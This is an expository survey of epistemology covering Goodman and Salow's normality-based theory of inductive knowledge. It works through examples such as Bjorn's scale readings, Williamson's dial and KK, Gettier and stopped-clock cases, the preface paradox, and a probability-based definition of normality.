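The problem of remaining undecided about one strange coin also arises for laws of nature, where it may seem less tolerable. Andrew Bacon has pointed out that people learn laws much as they would learn about the coin, by seeing the same result repeatedly until they conclude that it is not due to chance. Goodman and Salow add that measurement raises a similar problem, because errors in an instrument's readings come partly from many small chance events.

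Suppose 100 independent events affect the reading on Bjorn's scale, and each is equally likely to move it up or down by a tenth of a pound. These shifts mostly cancel out, so the reading is within three pounds of his true weight about 99.8% of the time. But on Smith's view, a world where all 100 shifts go the same way is as normal as any other. So if Bjorn has no other information about his weight, he is justified in believing only that it is within ten pounds of the reading. If there were 10,000 shifts of a hundredth of a pound each, the typical error would be the same, but he would be justified in believing only that his weight was within 100 pounds of the reading.

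Smith grants that some ordinary beliefs may require people to dismiss possibilities that are merely unlikely. He says such beliefs are justified only with some probabilistic qualification. Bjorn could then believe that his weight is *very probably* within three pounds of the reading, which may be enough for practical purposes.

This reply is harder to accept if perception is noisy too. Random activity in Bruce's eyes or brain could occasionally make a red screen look blue to him, with no hallucination or trick of the light to explain the mistake. Bruce would then be justified in believing only that the screen is probably blue, just like the owner in the next room. Smith could reply that so many small errors adding up would need a special explanation, but he denies that a long run of heads needs one.

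## Knowledge from two relations of normality

Smith's theory compares worlds by a single relation, so it cannot represent small differences in normality that add up to a large one. Goodman and Salow use two relations. One world can be *at least as normal* as another, and it can also be *sufficiently more normal*, meaning enough more normal that a person can rule out the other world.

### Normality structures

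Goodman and Salow (2021), in *Knowledge from Probability*, state the formal definition. A normality structure consists of:

- a set of states, each of which settles everything about some subject, such as Bjorn's weight and what his scale reads;
- a collection of possible bodies of evidence, each of which is a non-empty set of states;
- a set of worlds, each of which pairs a state with a body of evidence containing it;
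- the two relations of normality between worlds.

Since the actual state always belongs to the evidence, evidence is always true. The open worlds are those that combine the person's present evidence with a state which that evidence allows, so the person has the same evidence in all of them. Goodman and Salow call this assumption transparency.

"At least as normal" is reflexive and transitive, like the orderings above. If u is sufficiently more normal than v, then u is at least as normal as v, and no world is sufficiently more normal than itself. If u is at least as normal as v, v is sufficiently more normal than w, and w is at least as normal as x, then u is sufficiently more normal than x.

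It follows that if u is sufficiently more normal than v, then v is not at least as normal as u. Otherwise, the chaining rule would make u sufficiently more normal than itself, which is impossible.

In Bjorn's case, the scale reads 175.4 pounds, and each open world corresponds to one weight he might have. The error in a world is the difference between that weight and 175.4. One world is at least as normal as another if its error is no larger, and sufficiently more normal if its error is at least one pound smaller. So a world where the scale is off by half a pound is more normal than one where it is off by 1.2 pounds, but not sufficiently more normal.

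### What Bjorn believes

A person's belief set contains every open world unless some other open world is sufficiently more normal than it. In a later statement of the idea, Goodman and Salow write that people may believe their circumstances "aren't especially abnormal".

The most normal world is the one where Bjorn weighs exactly 175.4 pounds. It is sufficiently more normal than every world with an error of one pound or more, and no world is sufficiently more normal than a world with an error of less than one pound. Bjorn therefore believes that he weighs more than 174.4 and less than 176.4 pounds. He has this belief whatever he really weighs, because the belief set depends only on his evidence and the normality relations. The belief is true if he weighs 174.9 pounds and false if he weighs 173.9.

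The rule also works in some cases where no world is the most normal. If Bjorn learned only that the scale was not perfectly accurate, then for every world compatible with what he learned there would be another with a smaller error, so the simplest rule would have him believe everything. On the two-relation rule, he would believe that the error was no more than one pound.

### Five principles about knowledge

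A person's knowledge set contains the worlds compatible with everything they know. Goodman and Salow place five conditions on it.

| Principle | Condition |
|---|---|
| Factivity | The actual world is in the knowledge set. |
| Evidential knowledge | Only open worlds are in the knowledge set. |
| Inductive knowledge | No world sufficiently less normal than the actual one is in the knowledge set. |
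| Inductive limits | An open world is in the knowledge set if no open world is sufficiently more normal than it. |
| Convexity | An open world is in the knowledge set if it is at least as normal as some world already there. |

Inductive limits puts the whole belief set inside the knowledge set, so people know only what they believe. Convexity prevents the knowledge set from having gaps, so if Bjorn cannot rule out an error of a certain size, he cannot rule out a smaller one either.

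If Bjorn weighs exactly 175.4 pounds, the principle of inductive knowledge rules out errors of one pound or more, and the principle of inductive limits leaves all smaller errors possible. He therefore knows exactly those things that he believes.

If he weighs 174.9 pounds, the actual error is half a pound. The knowledge set must then include errors below one pound and exclude errors of 1.5 pounds or more, but nothing settles whether it includes the errors in between. If he weighs 173.9 pounds, factivity and convexity keep every error up to 1.5 pounds in the set, and inductive knowledge excludes errors of 2.5 pounds or more. The errors in between are again unsettled, and the rival definitions of knowledge treat them differently.

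### Why not use a single relation?

A simpler theory divides worlds into normal and abnormal ones. Daniel Greco proposed a version in 2014. On this view, a person in a normal world knows whatever follows from their evidence and the fact that conditions are normal, while a person in an abnormal world knows only what their evidence entails. Goodman and Salow see this view as a descendant of Hume's idea, as traditionally read, that all induction rests on one principle, the uniformity of nature.

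Suppose errors below one pound are normal and all others abnormal. If Bjorn weighs 175.4 or 174.9 pounds, he knows his weight to within a pound of the reading. But if he weighs 173.9, he learns nothing about his weight from the scale, not even that it is below 300 pounds. He should learn less from a scale that is 1.5 pounds out than from an accurate one, but more than from one that is 50 pounds out. Sam Carter and, separately, Alexander Bird and Richard Pettigrew have pointed out that dividing worlds into just normal and abnormal cannot yield three different amounts of knowledge from the same evidence.

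A theory can allow many levels of normality without a second relation if it accepts *collapse*, the assumption that every difference in normality is sufficient. If any two open worlds are also comparable, the five principles determine the knowledge set. By factivity and convexity, the set includes every open world at least as normal as the actual one. Any other open world is less normal, and by collapse sufficiently less normal, so inductive knowledge excludes it. Knowledge then fits the definition of safe belief that Baltag and Smets use.

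If smaller errors are always more normal, collapse implies that Bjorn would learn his exact weight, to any number of decimal places, from a perfectly accurate scale. To avoid this bad result, a defender of collapse has to treat some errors of different sizes as equally normal.

One option is to sort errors into bands, such as below one pound and from one to just under two pounds. Stalnaker's 2015 treatment of a similar case in effect does this. If the error rises from 0.1 to 0.9 pounds, Bjorn's knowledge stays the same, but if it rises from 0.99 to 1.01, he suddenly knows his weight only to within two pounds. The other option is to treat all errors below one pound as equally normal and larger errors as less normal the larger they are. Bjorn's knowledge then shrinks gradually once the error passes one pound.

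Goodman and Salow find it unnatural that some increases in error should make a world less normal while others do not. A defender of collapse could reply that a scale built to be accurate to within a pound is working normally whenever its error is within that range. This reply would explain one boundary, but not a series of bands. It also relies on the functional reading of normality, which is hard to apply to judging a stranger's height by eye.

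### Three definitions of knowledge

Without collapse, the five principles leave gaps that a definition of knowledge must fill. One definition, from Goodman and Salow's earlier work, lets people know as much as the principles allow. They call it *k-normality*, with "k" for knowledge. On this definition, the knowledge set contains the belief set together with every open world at least as normal as the actual one.

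The inductive limits principle requires the first part, and factivity and convexity require the second. Nothing more is needed, because both parts satisfy convexity. If v is at least as normal as some world u in the belief set, then v is in the belief set too, since any world sufficiently more normal than v would also be sufficiently more normal than u.

At the other extreme, people know as little as the principles allow. Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne proposed this view, *i-normality* ("i" for ignorance), in 2022. The knowledge set contains every open world that is not sufficiently less normal than the actual one, so the definition uses only one of the two relations. In Bjorn's case, it fills each gap with worlds he cannot rule out.

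| Bjorn's true weight | Believed range | Known range on k-normality | Known range on i-normality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175.4 | 174.4 to 176.4 | 174.4 to 176.4 | 174.4 to 176.4 |
| 174.9 | 174.4 to 176.4 | 174.4 to 176.4 | 173.9 to 176.9 |
| 173.9 | 174.4 to 176.4 | 173.9 to 176.9, including both ends | 172.9 to 177.9 |

The ranges in the table exclude their endpoints unless marked otherwise. On both definitions, Bjorn never knows more when the error is larger. On i-normality he knows less with every increase in the error, whereas on k-normality he loses no knowledge until the error reaches one pound.

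The third definition, *km-normality*, adds to k-normality a principle called *margins*, which requires the knowledge set to include every open world that is less normal than the actual one but not sufficiently less normal. The knowledge set is the smallest one that satisfies margins, inductive limits and convexity. It contains the belief set and every open world that is at least as normal as some open world *v*, where *v* is no more normal than the actual world and not sufficiently less normal than it. For Bjorn, this gives the same ranges as i-normality. The two definitions differ only when some open worlds are incomparable, and then i-normality can leave people knowing very little.

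### Knowledge at the edge

If Bjorn weighs 173.9 pounds, k-normality implies that he knows he weighs at least 173.9 pounds. Williamson calls this *cliff-edge knowledge*, because what Bjorn knows would be false if he weighed any less. In the scale example, k-normality allows such knowledge whenever the error is at least one pound. I-normality and km-normality never allow it, because for all Bjorn knows, the error could be slightly larger than it is.

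In this model, Bjorn can know a lower limit on his weight that is exactly right, using a scale that is 1.5 pounds out. This is less incredible than it may seem, because he does not know that he is at the edge. He falsely believes that he weighs more than 174.4 pounds, and what he knows is a weaker claim that follows from this belief. He has such cliff-edge knowledge only when his strongest belief about his weight is false.

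Timothy Williamson has argued since the 1990s that knowledge requires a margin for error. In *Very Improbable Knowing* (2013), he imagines someone looking from a distance at a dial with one hand and no markings. Suppose they can tell the hand's position only to within five minutes. If it points to 4:00, they know that it points somewhere between 3:55 and 4:05. If it pointed to 4:01, they would know only that it was between 3:56 and 4:06. For all they know, it points to 4:01, so they do not know that they know it is between 3:55 and 4:05, and the KK principle fails.

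They would know that the hand was between 3:55 and 4:05 only if it pointed to exactly 4:00. If the possible positions are a second apart, their knowledge leaves 601 of them open. If these are equally likely, the probability that they know this is only one in 601, even though they do. Spacing the positions more closely can bring the probability as close to zero as one likes. Williamson concludes that people can know something when it is almost certain, on their own evidence, that they do not know it.

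In a more detailed version, Williamson distinguishes the hand's real position from its apparent one, and assumes that the person knows the apparent position exactly. The person then knows that the real position is within a certain distance of the apparent one. That distance is a fixed margin plus the actual error. Apart from whether the endpoints count, i-normality yields the same pattern for Bjorn, who knows that his weight is within x pounds of 175.4, where x is one plus the scale's error in pounds.

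KK fails for Bjorn too. Suppose he weighs exactly 175.4 pounds and therefore knows that his weight is within a pound of the reading. For all he knows, he weighs 174.9 pounds, in which case he would know only that it is within 1.5 pounds. So he does not know that he knows it is within a pound. He does know that he knows it is within two pounds, and he knows that he knows that he knows it is within three.

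This might suggest measuring how good someone's knowledge is by how many times they can add "I know that". Salow argues in *Iterated Knowledge Isn’t Better Knowledge* that this measure is hopeless, because a person can go from one level of knowledge to arbitrarily many without knowing the original proposition any better.

### The dispute over KK

On k-normality, whenever Bjorn knows something, he knows that he knows it, for much the same reason that safe belief satisfies KK. The only new case is worlds in the belief set that are less normal than the actual one. In those worlds he would know exactly what he believes, which includes everything he actually knows.

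Anyone who accepts KK has reason to accept cliff-edge knowledge as well. Suppose instead that knowing a lower limit always required a margin of a tenth of a pound, so that Bjorn could know he weighed more than 174.4 pounds only if he weighed more than 174.5. Suppose he also knew about this requirement. If he weighs exactly 175.4 pounds and knows that he weighs more than 174.4, then by KK he knows that he knows this, so he can infer that he weighs more than 174.5. By the same reasoning, he can then infer that he weighs more than 174.6. After ten such steps, he would know that he weighs more than 175.4 pounds, which is false.

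Williamson takes arguments of this kind to refute KK, but Stalnaker, Greco, and Goodman and Salow in their earlier work have used versions of k-normality to defend cliff-edge knowledge. Defenders of k-normality deny that there is any fixed margin. On their view, if Bjorn weighs 174.41 pounds, he still knows that he weighs more than 174.4, even though the difference is only a hundredth of a pound.

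Williamson based his margins on the idea that a known belief could not easily have been false. Goodman and Salow show that the ban on cliff-edge knowledge follows from i-normality without this idea, so objections to the idea do not settle the dispute. They also answer Williamson's complaint that combining cliff-edge knowledge with inexact knowledge makes small errors strangely irrelevant. On k-normality, errors below one pound affect how normal a world is, but they cannot reduce what Bjorn knows, because no one could know that such an error had not occurred. This explains the pattern but does not remove it, since Bjorn still knows exactly as much when the scale is 0.9 pounds out as when it is perfect.

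One drawback of margins is that if the scale is off by any amount, Bjorn has a reasonable and true belief about his weight that is not knowledge. Since measurements are almost never perfectly accurate, people would almost never know everything they reasonably believed about a measured quantity. Margins also violate Stalnaker's principle that whoever believes something believes that they know it. Even if the scale is perfect, Bjorn believes that his weight is within a pound of the reading, but he doesn't believe that he knows this, because weighing 174.9 pounds is compatible with what he believes. Williamson regards this as "self-conscious modesty", not irrationality.

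The proof of KK from k-normality also relies on transparency, since it assumes that Bjorn has the same evidence in every open world. Colin Radford's example of an unconfident examinee shows how someone might reject this assumption. The examinee answers history questions correctly because of lessons they have forgotten, but thinks the answers are guesses. If the examinee knows the answers, they seem not to know that they do. Goodman and Salow suspect that in such cases the person's evidence does not settle what their evidence is, so the cases would count against transparency and not against k-normality.

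Williamson argues in *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry* that KK fails in the dial case even in much more complicated models than the original, as long as they keep certain general features, including rotational symmetry, which means that they look the same however one rotates the dial. Rotational symmetry alone does not refute KK, because if people always knew exactly how the hand appeared to them, one could apply k-normality to the dial, treat every position alike, and keep KK. A defender of KK who takes this route must hold that people can detect even the smallest change in how things look to them. Williamson finds this implausible, since "the inner world is not much easier to know than the outer".

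### An argument from chance

*Taking a chance on KK* (Goodman and Salow 2017) gives a different argument against KK, which does not use margins for error. It starts from the puzzle about flipping up to 1,000 fair coins until one lands heads. Unless people can know very little about the future, there must be a first coin that you know will not be flipped. Suppose it is coin 31. Then you know that coin 30 won't land tails, because if it did, coin 31 would be flipped.

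Suppose you know that if a fair coin will be flipped, you do not know that it won't land tails. By KK, you also know that you know that coin 30 won't land tails, so you can conclude that coin 30 won't be flipped. This contradicts the assumption that coin 31 is the first coin you know won't be flipped.

A defender of KK could restrict the principle to coins that are about to be flipped. At the start, the chance that coin 30 will land tails is less than one in a billion, so perhaps you can know that it won't. If you watched the first 29 coins land tails, you would lose this knowledge.

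But suppose you cannot see the results, and the first coin lands heads. The experiment is over, but you do not know it. When coin 30 would be due, you still know that it won't land tails. By KK, you know that you know this, so you can infer from the restricted principle that coin 30 is not about to be flipped. You would have learned something new about a finished experiment just by waiting.

The defender can retreat again and claim only that you cannot know a coin won't land tails if you *know* that someone is about to flip it. This is consistent with KK, but it gives up the natural thought that a substantial chance of being wrong prevents knowledge whether or not you know about that chance.

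### Gettier cases and stopped clocks

If knowledge were defined as reasonable true belief, the knowledge set would be the belief set plus only the actual world. This definition credited Ruth with too much knowledge when someone had kidnapped Tom. Convexity prevents this. If Bjorn weighs 173.9 pounds, his knowledge set must also include a weight of 174.1, because that weight involves a smaller error.

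Williamson has blamed this kind of mistake on definitions that combine two separate sets of worlds. This diagnosis would count against k-normality and km-normality, which also combine the belief set with a second set. Goodman and Salow reply that combining sets is harmless if the result satisfies convexity.

Convexity also explains Bertrand Russell's case of a stopped clock. You see a stopped clock that reads twelve, and it happens to be noon. Your belief that it is about noon is reasonable and true, but you do not know it. Seeing the stopped clock at 12:15 would be at least as normal as seeing it at noon, so 12:15 must be in your knowledge set.

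A small change to the case creates a problem for k-normality. Suppose you notice a queue forming at a coffee shop, which is slightly more normal on the hour than at a quarter past. The worlds where the clock has stopped and it is 12:15 are now slightly less normal than the actual one. If the most normal worlds with a broken clock are all within a few minutes of noon, k-normality implies that you come to know the time from a broken clock. With margins, the difference is too small, so you still cannot rule out 12:15. Goodman and Salow call this an important reason to accept margins, though less decisive than it first appears.

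The definitions also differ on whether a person whose reasonable beliefs are all true can be in a Gettier case. Bjorn is in such a case on i-normality if he weighs 174.9 pounds. Such cases are impossible on k-normality, because a person knows everything they believe when the actual world is in their belief set.

Alvin Goldman's example of fake barns may look like such a case. Henry sees a real barn and believes it is a barn, unaware that the area is full of barn façades. Many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn, and Williamson likens the example to the cases his margins create. Goodman and Salow answer that Henry does have a false belief, since he reasonably believes that he is not surrounded by fake barns, and if so, the example does not support margins.

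### Lewis's rules and safety from error

In 1996, David Lewis proposed that a person knows something if their evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those one may properly ignore. He gave rules for what one may ignore, and Goodman and Salow find counterparts for most of these rules. One may never ignore the actual world, which corresponds to factivity. One may usually ignore failures of perception, memory and testimony, which makes inductive knowledge possible. If one may not ignore a possibility, one may not ignore others that resemble it, which has an effect similar to convexity.

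Goodman and Salow's theory has no counterpart to Lewis's rule of attention, on which people cannot properly ignore a possibility they are attending to. Under Lewis's rule, once someone asks whether Bjorn's scale might be 20 pounds out, the people discussing it can no longer truly say that he knows his weight to within a few pounds. For Goodman and Salow, raising the question does not by itself change Bjorn's evidence or make such an error more normal. They also replace Lewis's varied list of rules with two relations and a notion of evidence, which makes their theory easier to study. This simplification is less impressive if normality itself remains unexplained, since Lewis at least states his rules in familiar terms.

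Another rival account starts from the idea that knowledge is belief that is safe from error. In a simple version, a person knows whatever is true in all the open worlds sufficiently close to the actual one. This causes a problem because closeness is symmetric. Suppose Bjorn's scale reads 175.4 pounds. If he weighs 173.9, then for all he knows he weighs 175.4, so the two worlds must be close. But then if he weighs 175.4, he cannot rule out 173.9, although an accurate scale should let him do so. The result is worse with a bigger error. If he cannot rule out the weight shown when the scale reads 20 pounds too high, then he cannot rule out being 20 pounds lighter than the weight shown when the scale is accurate.

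Normality avoids this because it goes in one direction. A safety theorist can also avoid it by giving up the simple version of safety. In Williamson's model of real and apparent positions, someone who badly misperceives the hand cannot rule out that they see it correctly, while someone who sees it correctly can rule out that they badly misperceive it.

The two approaches also differ when luck makes an unreliable method safe. Duncan Pritchard describes a man named Temp, whose broken thermometer gives random readings while someone secretly adjusts the heating to match them. Temp could not easily be wrong about the temperature, but he does not seem to learn it from the thermometer. A world with the same broken thermometer and a different temperature, where nobody adjusts the heating, would be at least as normal as Temp's, so by convexity he cannot rule it out.

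By the same reasoning, an unusually good instrument can leave a person knowing less than an ordinary one would. Suppose Bjorn thinks his scale is ordinary, but it is a laboratory scale. Its error is extreme for a laboratory scale but would be normal for an ordinary one. A world where the scale is ordinary and its error is extreme even by ordinary standards is at least as normal as the actual world, so Bjorn cannot rule it out. He could have ruled it out if his scale had been ordinary, with the same reading and the same error. Carter holds instead that unusually favourable conditions can make knowledge easier to acquire. Goodman and Salow reply that Bjorn has no evidence that his scale is so good, so its quality cannot help him know more about his weight.

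## Independent errors and incomparable worlds

We can easily order Bjorn's worlds from most to least normal by how far the single scale is off. *Comparability* is the assumption that we can always make such an ordering: of any two worlds in which a person has the same evidence, one is at least as normal as the other. This assumption is much harder to accept when things can go wrong in two unrelated ways.

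Goodman and Salow suppose that Bjorn also takes his temperature, with a thermometer that reads 98.6°F. If the scale is badly wrong but the thermometer is accurate, he should still learn roughly what his temperature is, and likewise for his weight if only the thermometer is badly wrong. Something is nearly always going wrong somewhere, so if errors could stop people from learning about unrelated matters, people would know far less than they think.

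Comparability rules out this pattern of knowledge. Let S be a world where only the scale is badly wrong, and T a world where only the thermometer is. The displays are the same in both worlds, so Bjorn has the same evidence in both.

1. By comparability, one of the two worlds is at least as normal as the other. Suppose T is at least as normal as S.
2. If S is the actual world, it is in Bjorn's knowledge set, because whatever he knows is true.
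3. By convexity, the knowledge set also contains every open world at least as normal as S, including T.
4. So in S, Bjorn cannot rule out that the thermometer is badly wrong, and he does not know his temperature.

If S is instead at least as normal as T, the same reasoning shows that he does not know his weight in T. Making one kind of failure much more normal than the other doesn't solve the problem. If scales often fail and thermometers hardly ever do, Bjorn may know his temperature even when his scale is bad, but a bad thermometer will still prevent him from knowing his weight.

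Goodman and Salow credit Hans Rott (2004) and Stalnaker (2006) with similar arguments against the defeasibility theory, on which no truth could overturn what a person knows. In S, exactly one instrument has failed. If T is at least as plausible as S, learning this would make Bjorn stop trusting the thermometer, so the theory implies that he never knew his temperature. In *The Stability Theory of Knowledge and Belief Revision* (2005), Mechtenberg replied that the problems Rott raised are no reason to reject this kind of theory, but might be a reason to depart from AGM. Giving up comparability is one way to do so, since AGM revision always amounts to using a total ordering.

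### A separate ordering for each instrument

We can keep the two errors separate by ordering worlds separately for each instrument. One world is then at least as normal as another overall only if it is at least as normal with respect to both instruments. It is sufficiently more normal overall if it is also sufficiently more normal with respect to at least one instrument. S and T are incomparable because each is more normal than the other with respect to one instrument.

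Suppose each of the two readings is ordinary, odd or bizarre, depending on how far it is from the truth. There are then nine worlds. An ordinary reading is sufficiently more normal than a bizarre one. An odd reading is between them in normality, but it is neither sufficiently less normal than an ordinary reading nor sufficiently more normal than a bizarre one. Any world with a bizarre reading is sufficiently less normal than a world that differs only in having an ordinary reading in its place. Bjorn's belief set therefore contains the four worlds where neither reading is bizarre.

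What Bjorn knows depends on which definition of knowledge is correct. The table covers the case where the scale's reading is in fact ordinary. It shows how many worlds his knowledge leaves open and whether he can rule out that the reading is bizarre.

| Thermometer reading | k-normality | km-normality | i-normality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4, yes | 4, yes | 4, yes |
| Odd | 4, yes | 6, yes | 7, no |
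| Bizarre | 5, yes | 6, yes | 8, no |

Bjorn learns about his weight on k-normality and km-normality however wrong the thermometer is, but on i-normality even an odd thermometer reading prevents him from learning about it. This is because, on i-normality, he can rule out only worlds sufficiently less normal than the actual one. Every world incomparable with the actual one therefore remains open, including the world where the scale's reading is bizarre and the thermometer's is ordinary.

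The same difficulty can arise with a single instrument. Stewart Cohen and Juan Comesaña hold that if the scale reads much too low, Bjorn can still know that it does not read much too high. Comparability rules this out for the same reason. If readings that are too low are incomparable with readings that are too high, Bjorn can have this knowledge on k-normality and km-normality. But on i-normality, if the scale read even slightly too low, Bjorn would know no lower limit on his weight.

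Letting people rule out every world incomparable with the actual one would not repair i-normality. If the scale read slightly too high, Bjorn would then know that it did not read too low by any amount, which is clearly wrong. The other two definitions avoid this because they always leave every world in the belief set open, including worlds with small errors in either direction. Goodman and Salow keep comparability for a single scale because a model that satisfies it extends more neatly to repeated weighings.

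Comparability also affects the dispute about margins. If comparability holds, i-normality is the simplest of the three definitions, and it implies margins. If comparability fails, i-normality is too sceptical, and k-normality, which does without margins, is simpler than km-normality. Goodman and Salow see this as some support for accepting comparability and margins together or rejecting both, though they think other considerations also matter.

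### Hundreds of instruments and the preface

With many instruments, separate orderings let people know things that are very improbable on their evidence. Suppose an ordinary reading is ten times as probable as an odd one, and an odd one ten times as probable as a bizarre one. Each reading then has a 1 in 111 chance of being bizarre. Bjorn consults 500 independent instruments, of which 450 in fact give ordinary readings. On both k-normality and km-normality, he knows that none of those 450 readings is bizarre, even though the probability of this on his evidence is less than 2%.

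The preface paradox, which David Makinson posed in 1965, has the same structure. Suppose most of the claims in a historian's book are true and well researched. The historian seems to know each of those claims and, by closure, their conjunction, however improbable it is. The conjunction is at least true, and a defender of separate orderings can accept that the historian knows it. Williamson has defended knowledge of improbable propositions on other grounds.

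The theory's implications for belief are harder to defend. Since the belief set contains only worlds where nothing is bizarre, Bjorn should believe that all 500 readings are free of bizarre errors, which is only about 1% probable. Likewise, the historian should not admit in the preface that the book contains mistakes, and Smith's dinner host should expect all fifty guests to come.

### Letting the question vary

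Goodman and Salow's alternative keeps comparability and makes "knows" depend on a question supplied by the context. The ordering ranks worlds by how probable their answers to that question are. If the question is how much Bjorn weighs, worlds that differ only in his temperature are equally normal, so a broken thermometer cannot prevent him from knowing his weight. Likewise, a broken scale cannot prevent him from knowing his temperature if that is the question. The proof against independent knowledge still holds for each question taken alone, but people usually say that Bjorn knows his weight when they are discussing his weight.

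The answer is less convincing when Bjorn's temperature and weight are both under discussion. With the probabilities above, if the question is how accurate both instruments are, a world with a bizarre scale reading and an ordinary thermometer reading is exactly as normal as one with the errors reversed. On this ordering, if only the thermometer has failed, Bjorn knows neither his temperature nor his weight. Yet a nurse recording both could naturally say, "He knows his weight but not his temperature." To count this as true, a defender would have to hold that the question changes mid-sentence.

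Goodman and Salow illustrate the trade-off between questions with ten people who each flip a fair coin until it lands heads. Suppose a person's beliefs must have a probability of at least 95%. If the question is how many tails there will be in total, the person believes there will be at most 18, but leaves open that one coin will need 19 flips. If the question is how long the experiment will last, they believe no coin will need more than eight flips, but leave open as many as 70 tails in total. If the question is the exact outcome of every coin, they again leave open 18 tails in total and 19 flips for one coin, so this question does not combine the limit of 18 tails with the limit of eight flips.

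The historian's case works in the same way. The historian knows most of the claims in the book, each relative to some natural question, but there is no single question relative to which they know all of these claims. Relative to each question, what they know is closed under conjunction and highly probable. They can also know that the preface is right. Suppose the book makes 1,000 independent claims, each 99% probable. The chance that none is false is less than one in 20,000, so relative to the question of how many are false, the historian can know that some are.

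All this depends on which questions a context can supply, and Goodman and Salow call it an urgent problem to explain how the context determines the question. If there were no restrictions on the question, knowledge could be too easy to obtain. Relative to the question "Is p true?", a person knows p whenever p is true and probable enough. Someone who looked at a stopped clock at noon would then know that it was about noon, if their evidence made this probable enough. Goodman and Salow suggest that such cases may be a reason to deny that any context supplies questions of this form.

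### A normal amount of error

Carter and Goldstein (2021), in *The Normality of Error*, want the historian to be able to believe both the preface and each claim in the book. They imagine a weather station with 100 instruments. It would be abnormal for any particular instrument to be wrong, but it would also be abnormal for all 100 to be exactly right. They therefore keep a separate ordering for each instrument and add one for the total error, on which some total above zero is the most normal. A person can rule out a world if it is significantly less normal than the actual one on at least one of these orderings.

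Without the added ordering, a person would know exactly what follows from combining what each instrument would teach them on its own. Carter and Goldstein note that Stalnaker made a similar proposal in 2006. That proposal gives the same results as km-normality in the nine-world case.

To see what the extra ordering adds, suppose thermometers in two rooms both read 75°F, while both rooms are actually 70°F. The total error is 10°F, which Carter and Goldstein stipulate is the normal amount. They set the margin at 2.5°F for each thermometer and 7.5°F for the total. Someone who reads both thermometers then knows that each room is between 67.5°F and 82.5°F, and that the total error is between 2.5°F and 17.5°F. This person therefore knows that at least one thermometer is wrong, but cannot rule out, for either one, that it is exactly right.

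Carter and Goldstein define justified belief in terms of knowledge: a person is justified in believing something if, for all they know, they know it. If the first thermometer were exactly right, the person would know that the first room was within 2.5°F of 75°F, so they are justified in believing this. The same goes for the second room. But they are not justified in believing that both rooms are within 2.5°F of 75°F, because they could know this only if both thermometers were exactly right, and they know that at least one is not. So justified belief is not closed under conjunction, even though knowledge still is.

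This definition also distinguishes the preface case from the lottery case. Lottery players know that they do not know their ticket will lose, so they are not justified in believing that it will. But the historian does not know, of any particular claim in the book, that they do not know it.

These orderings cannot be merged into one. A world without any error is more normal than a world with the normal amount of error when each instrument is considered separately, but less normal when the total error is considered. If being less normal on one ordering were enough to make a world less normal overall, each of these worlds would be less normal than the other.

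One awkward consequence is that what people are justified in believing depends on facts they cannot detect. If both thermometers had been exactly right, the person would have known, and so been justified in believing, that both rooms were within 2.5°F of 75°F. When the readings are the same but both thermometers are off by 5°F, the person is not justified in believing this. Smith's critics objected to this kind of dependence on hidden facts in the case of the eye exam.

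The numerical model also does not fully capture the original preface paradox. The historian's beliefs cannot all be true, but in these models a person's justified beliefs can always all be true, as long as no one is justified in believing both a proposition and its negation. For example, both rooms can be within 2.5°F of 75°F even though the total error is at least 2.5°F. Carter and Goldstein reply that someone who can say how large their errors are does not need inconsistent beliefs, but the historian admits only that some claim is false.

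### Closure, independence and probability

Carter and Goldstein's extra ordering also does not prevent improbable knowledge. As Goodman and Salow point out, if many readings are ordinary, a person still knows that none of them is bizarre. The difficulty comes from three attractive principles that conflict when there are enough instruments:

- People know whatever follows from everything they know.
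- Each accurate instrument gives people knowledge, in one and the same sense of "know", whatever errors the others make.
- People know only what is highly probable on their evidence.

A theory that uses separate orderings, with or without the extra one for total error, drops the requirement of high probability. If the theory instead lets the question vary, "know" no longer has a single sense.

With only two instruments, separate orderings are compatible with beliefs being highly probable, and they have the advantage of allowing the nurse's remark to be true without a change of question. With hundreds of instruments, they lead to a belief that is almost certainly false. Carter and Goldstein avoid this by giving up closure for justified belief, but closure was one of the main reasons for defining belief by an ordering instead of a probability threshold. Varying the question keeps both closure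 and high probability, so it is more attractive if someone can explain what fixes the question. Goodman and Salow do not choose between their two approaches.

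## Deriving the ordering from probability

Letting the question vary is part of a larger proposal. In *Knowledge from Probability*, Goodman and Salow define both relations of normality in terms of probability, so a theory of belief no longer has to take them as given. The probabilities come from updating a prior distribution on the person's evidence. Even people who doubt that anyone can know a law of nature usually accept that evidence makes some laws more probable than others, so Goodman and Salow try to explain inductive knowledge using only what these sceptics already accept.

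### Why the theory groups worlds together

Goodman and Salow use the example of a computer to show a problem with the obvious definition, on which one world is at least as normal as another if it is at least as probable. Your evidence makes it 99.999% probable that your computer will turn on. If it does, you will see it display a random ten-digit number, so the model needs a different world for each number.

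There are ten billion possible numbers, so each world where the computer turns on has a probability of just under one in ten billion. The computer stays off in only one world, which has a probability of one in 100,000. This world is about 100,000 times as probable as any other, so the obvious definition makes it the most normal.

If people believed whatever was true in the most normal worlds, you would believe that the computer won't turn on. Requiring a sufficient difference can prevent this belief, but it cannot make you believe, as you should, that the computer will turn on, because neither rule lets you disregard the most normal world.

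Goodman and Salow keep the detailed worlds, because a model with just one world where the computer turns on and one where it doesn't could not represent you learning the number. They group the worlds by their answers to a question, such as "Will the computer turn on?" One world is at least as normal as another if its answer to the question is at least as probable, given the evidence. The ten billion worlds where the computer turns on share an answer with a probability of 99.999%, so they are all equally normal, and more normal than the world where it stays off.

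### When a difference is sufficient

The second relation uses a threshold, *t*, such as 0.95. World *w* is sufficiently more normal than world *v* if, given that things are no more normal than in *w*, the probability that they are more normal than in *v* is at least *t*. To state this as a formula, let the typicality of a world, written τ, be the probability that things are no more normal than they are in that world. Then *w* is sufficiently more normal than *v* if and only if

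1 − τ(*v*) ÷ τ(*w*) ≥ *t*.

Take Ruth's evidence before she hears about the roads, and let the question be why Tom is late.

| World | Probability | Typicality | Probability that things are more normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| Breakdown | 0.295 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Forgetting | 0.295 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Kidnapping | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With a threshold of 0.95, traffic is sufficiently more normal than kidnapping (1 − 0.01 = 0.99), but not than breakdown or forgetting (1 − 0.60 = 0.40). Ruth therefore believes that nobody has kidnapped Tom and has no view on which of the other three explanations is right.

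To find what a person believes, we list the answers to the question from most to least probable and add up their probabilities until the total reaches the threshold. We also include any answers that tie with the last one added. The person believes that one of the included answers is true.

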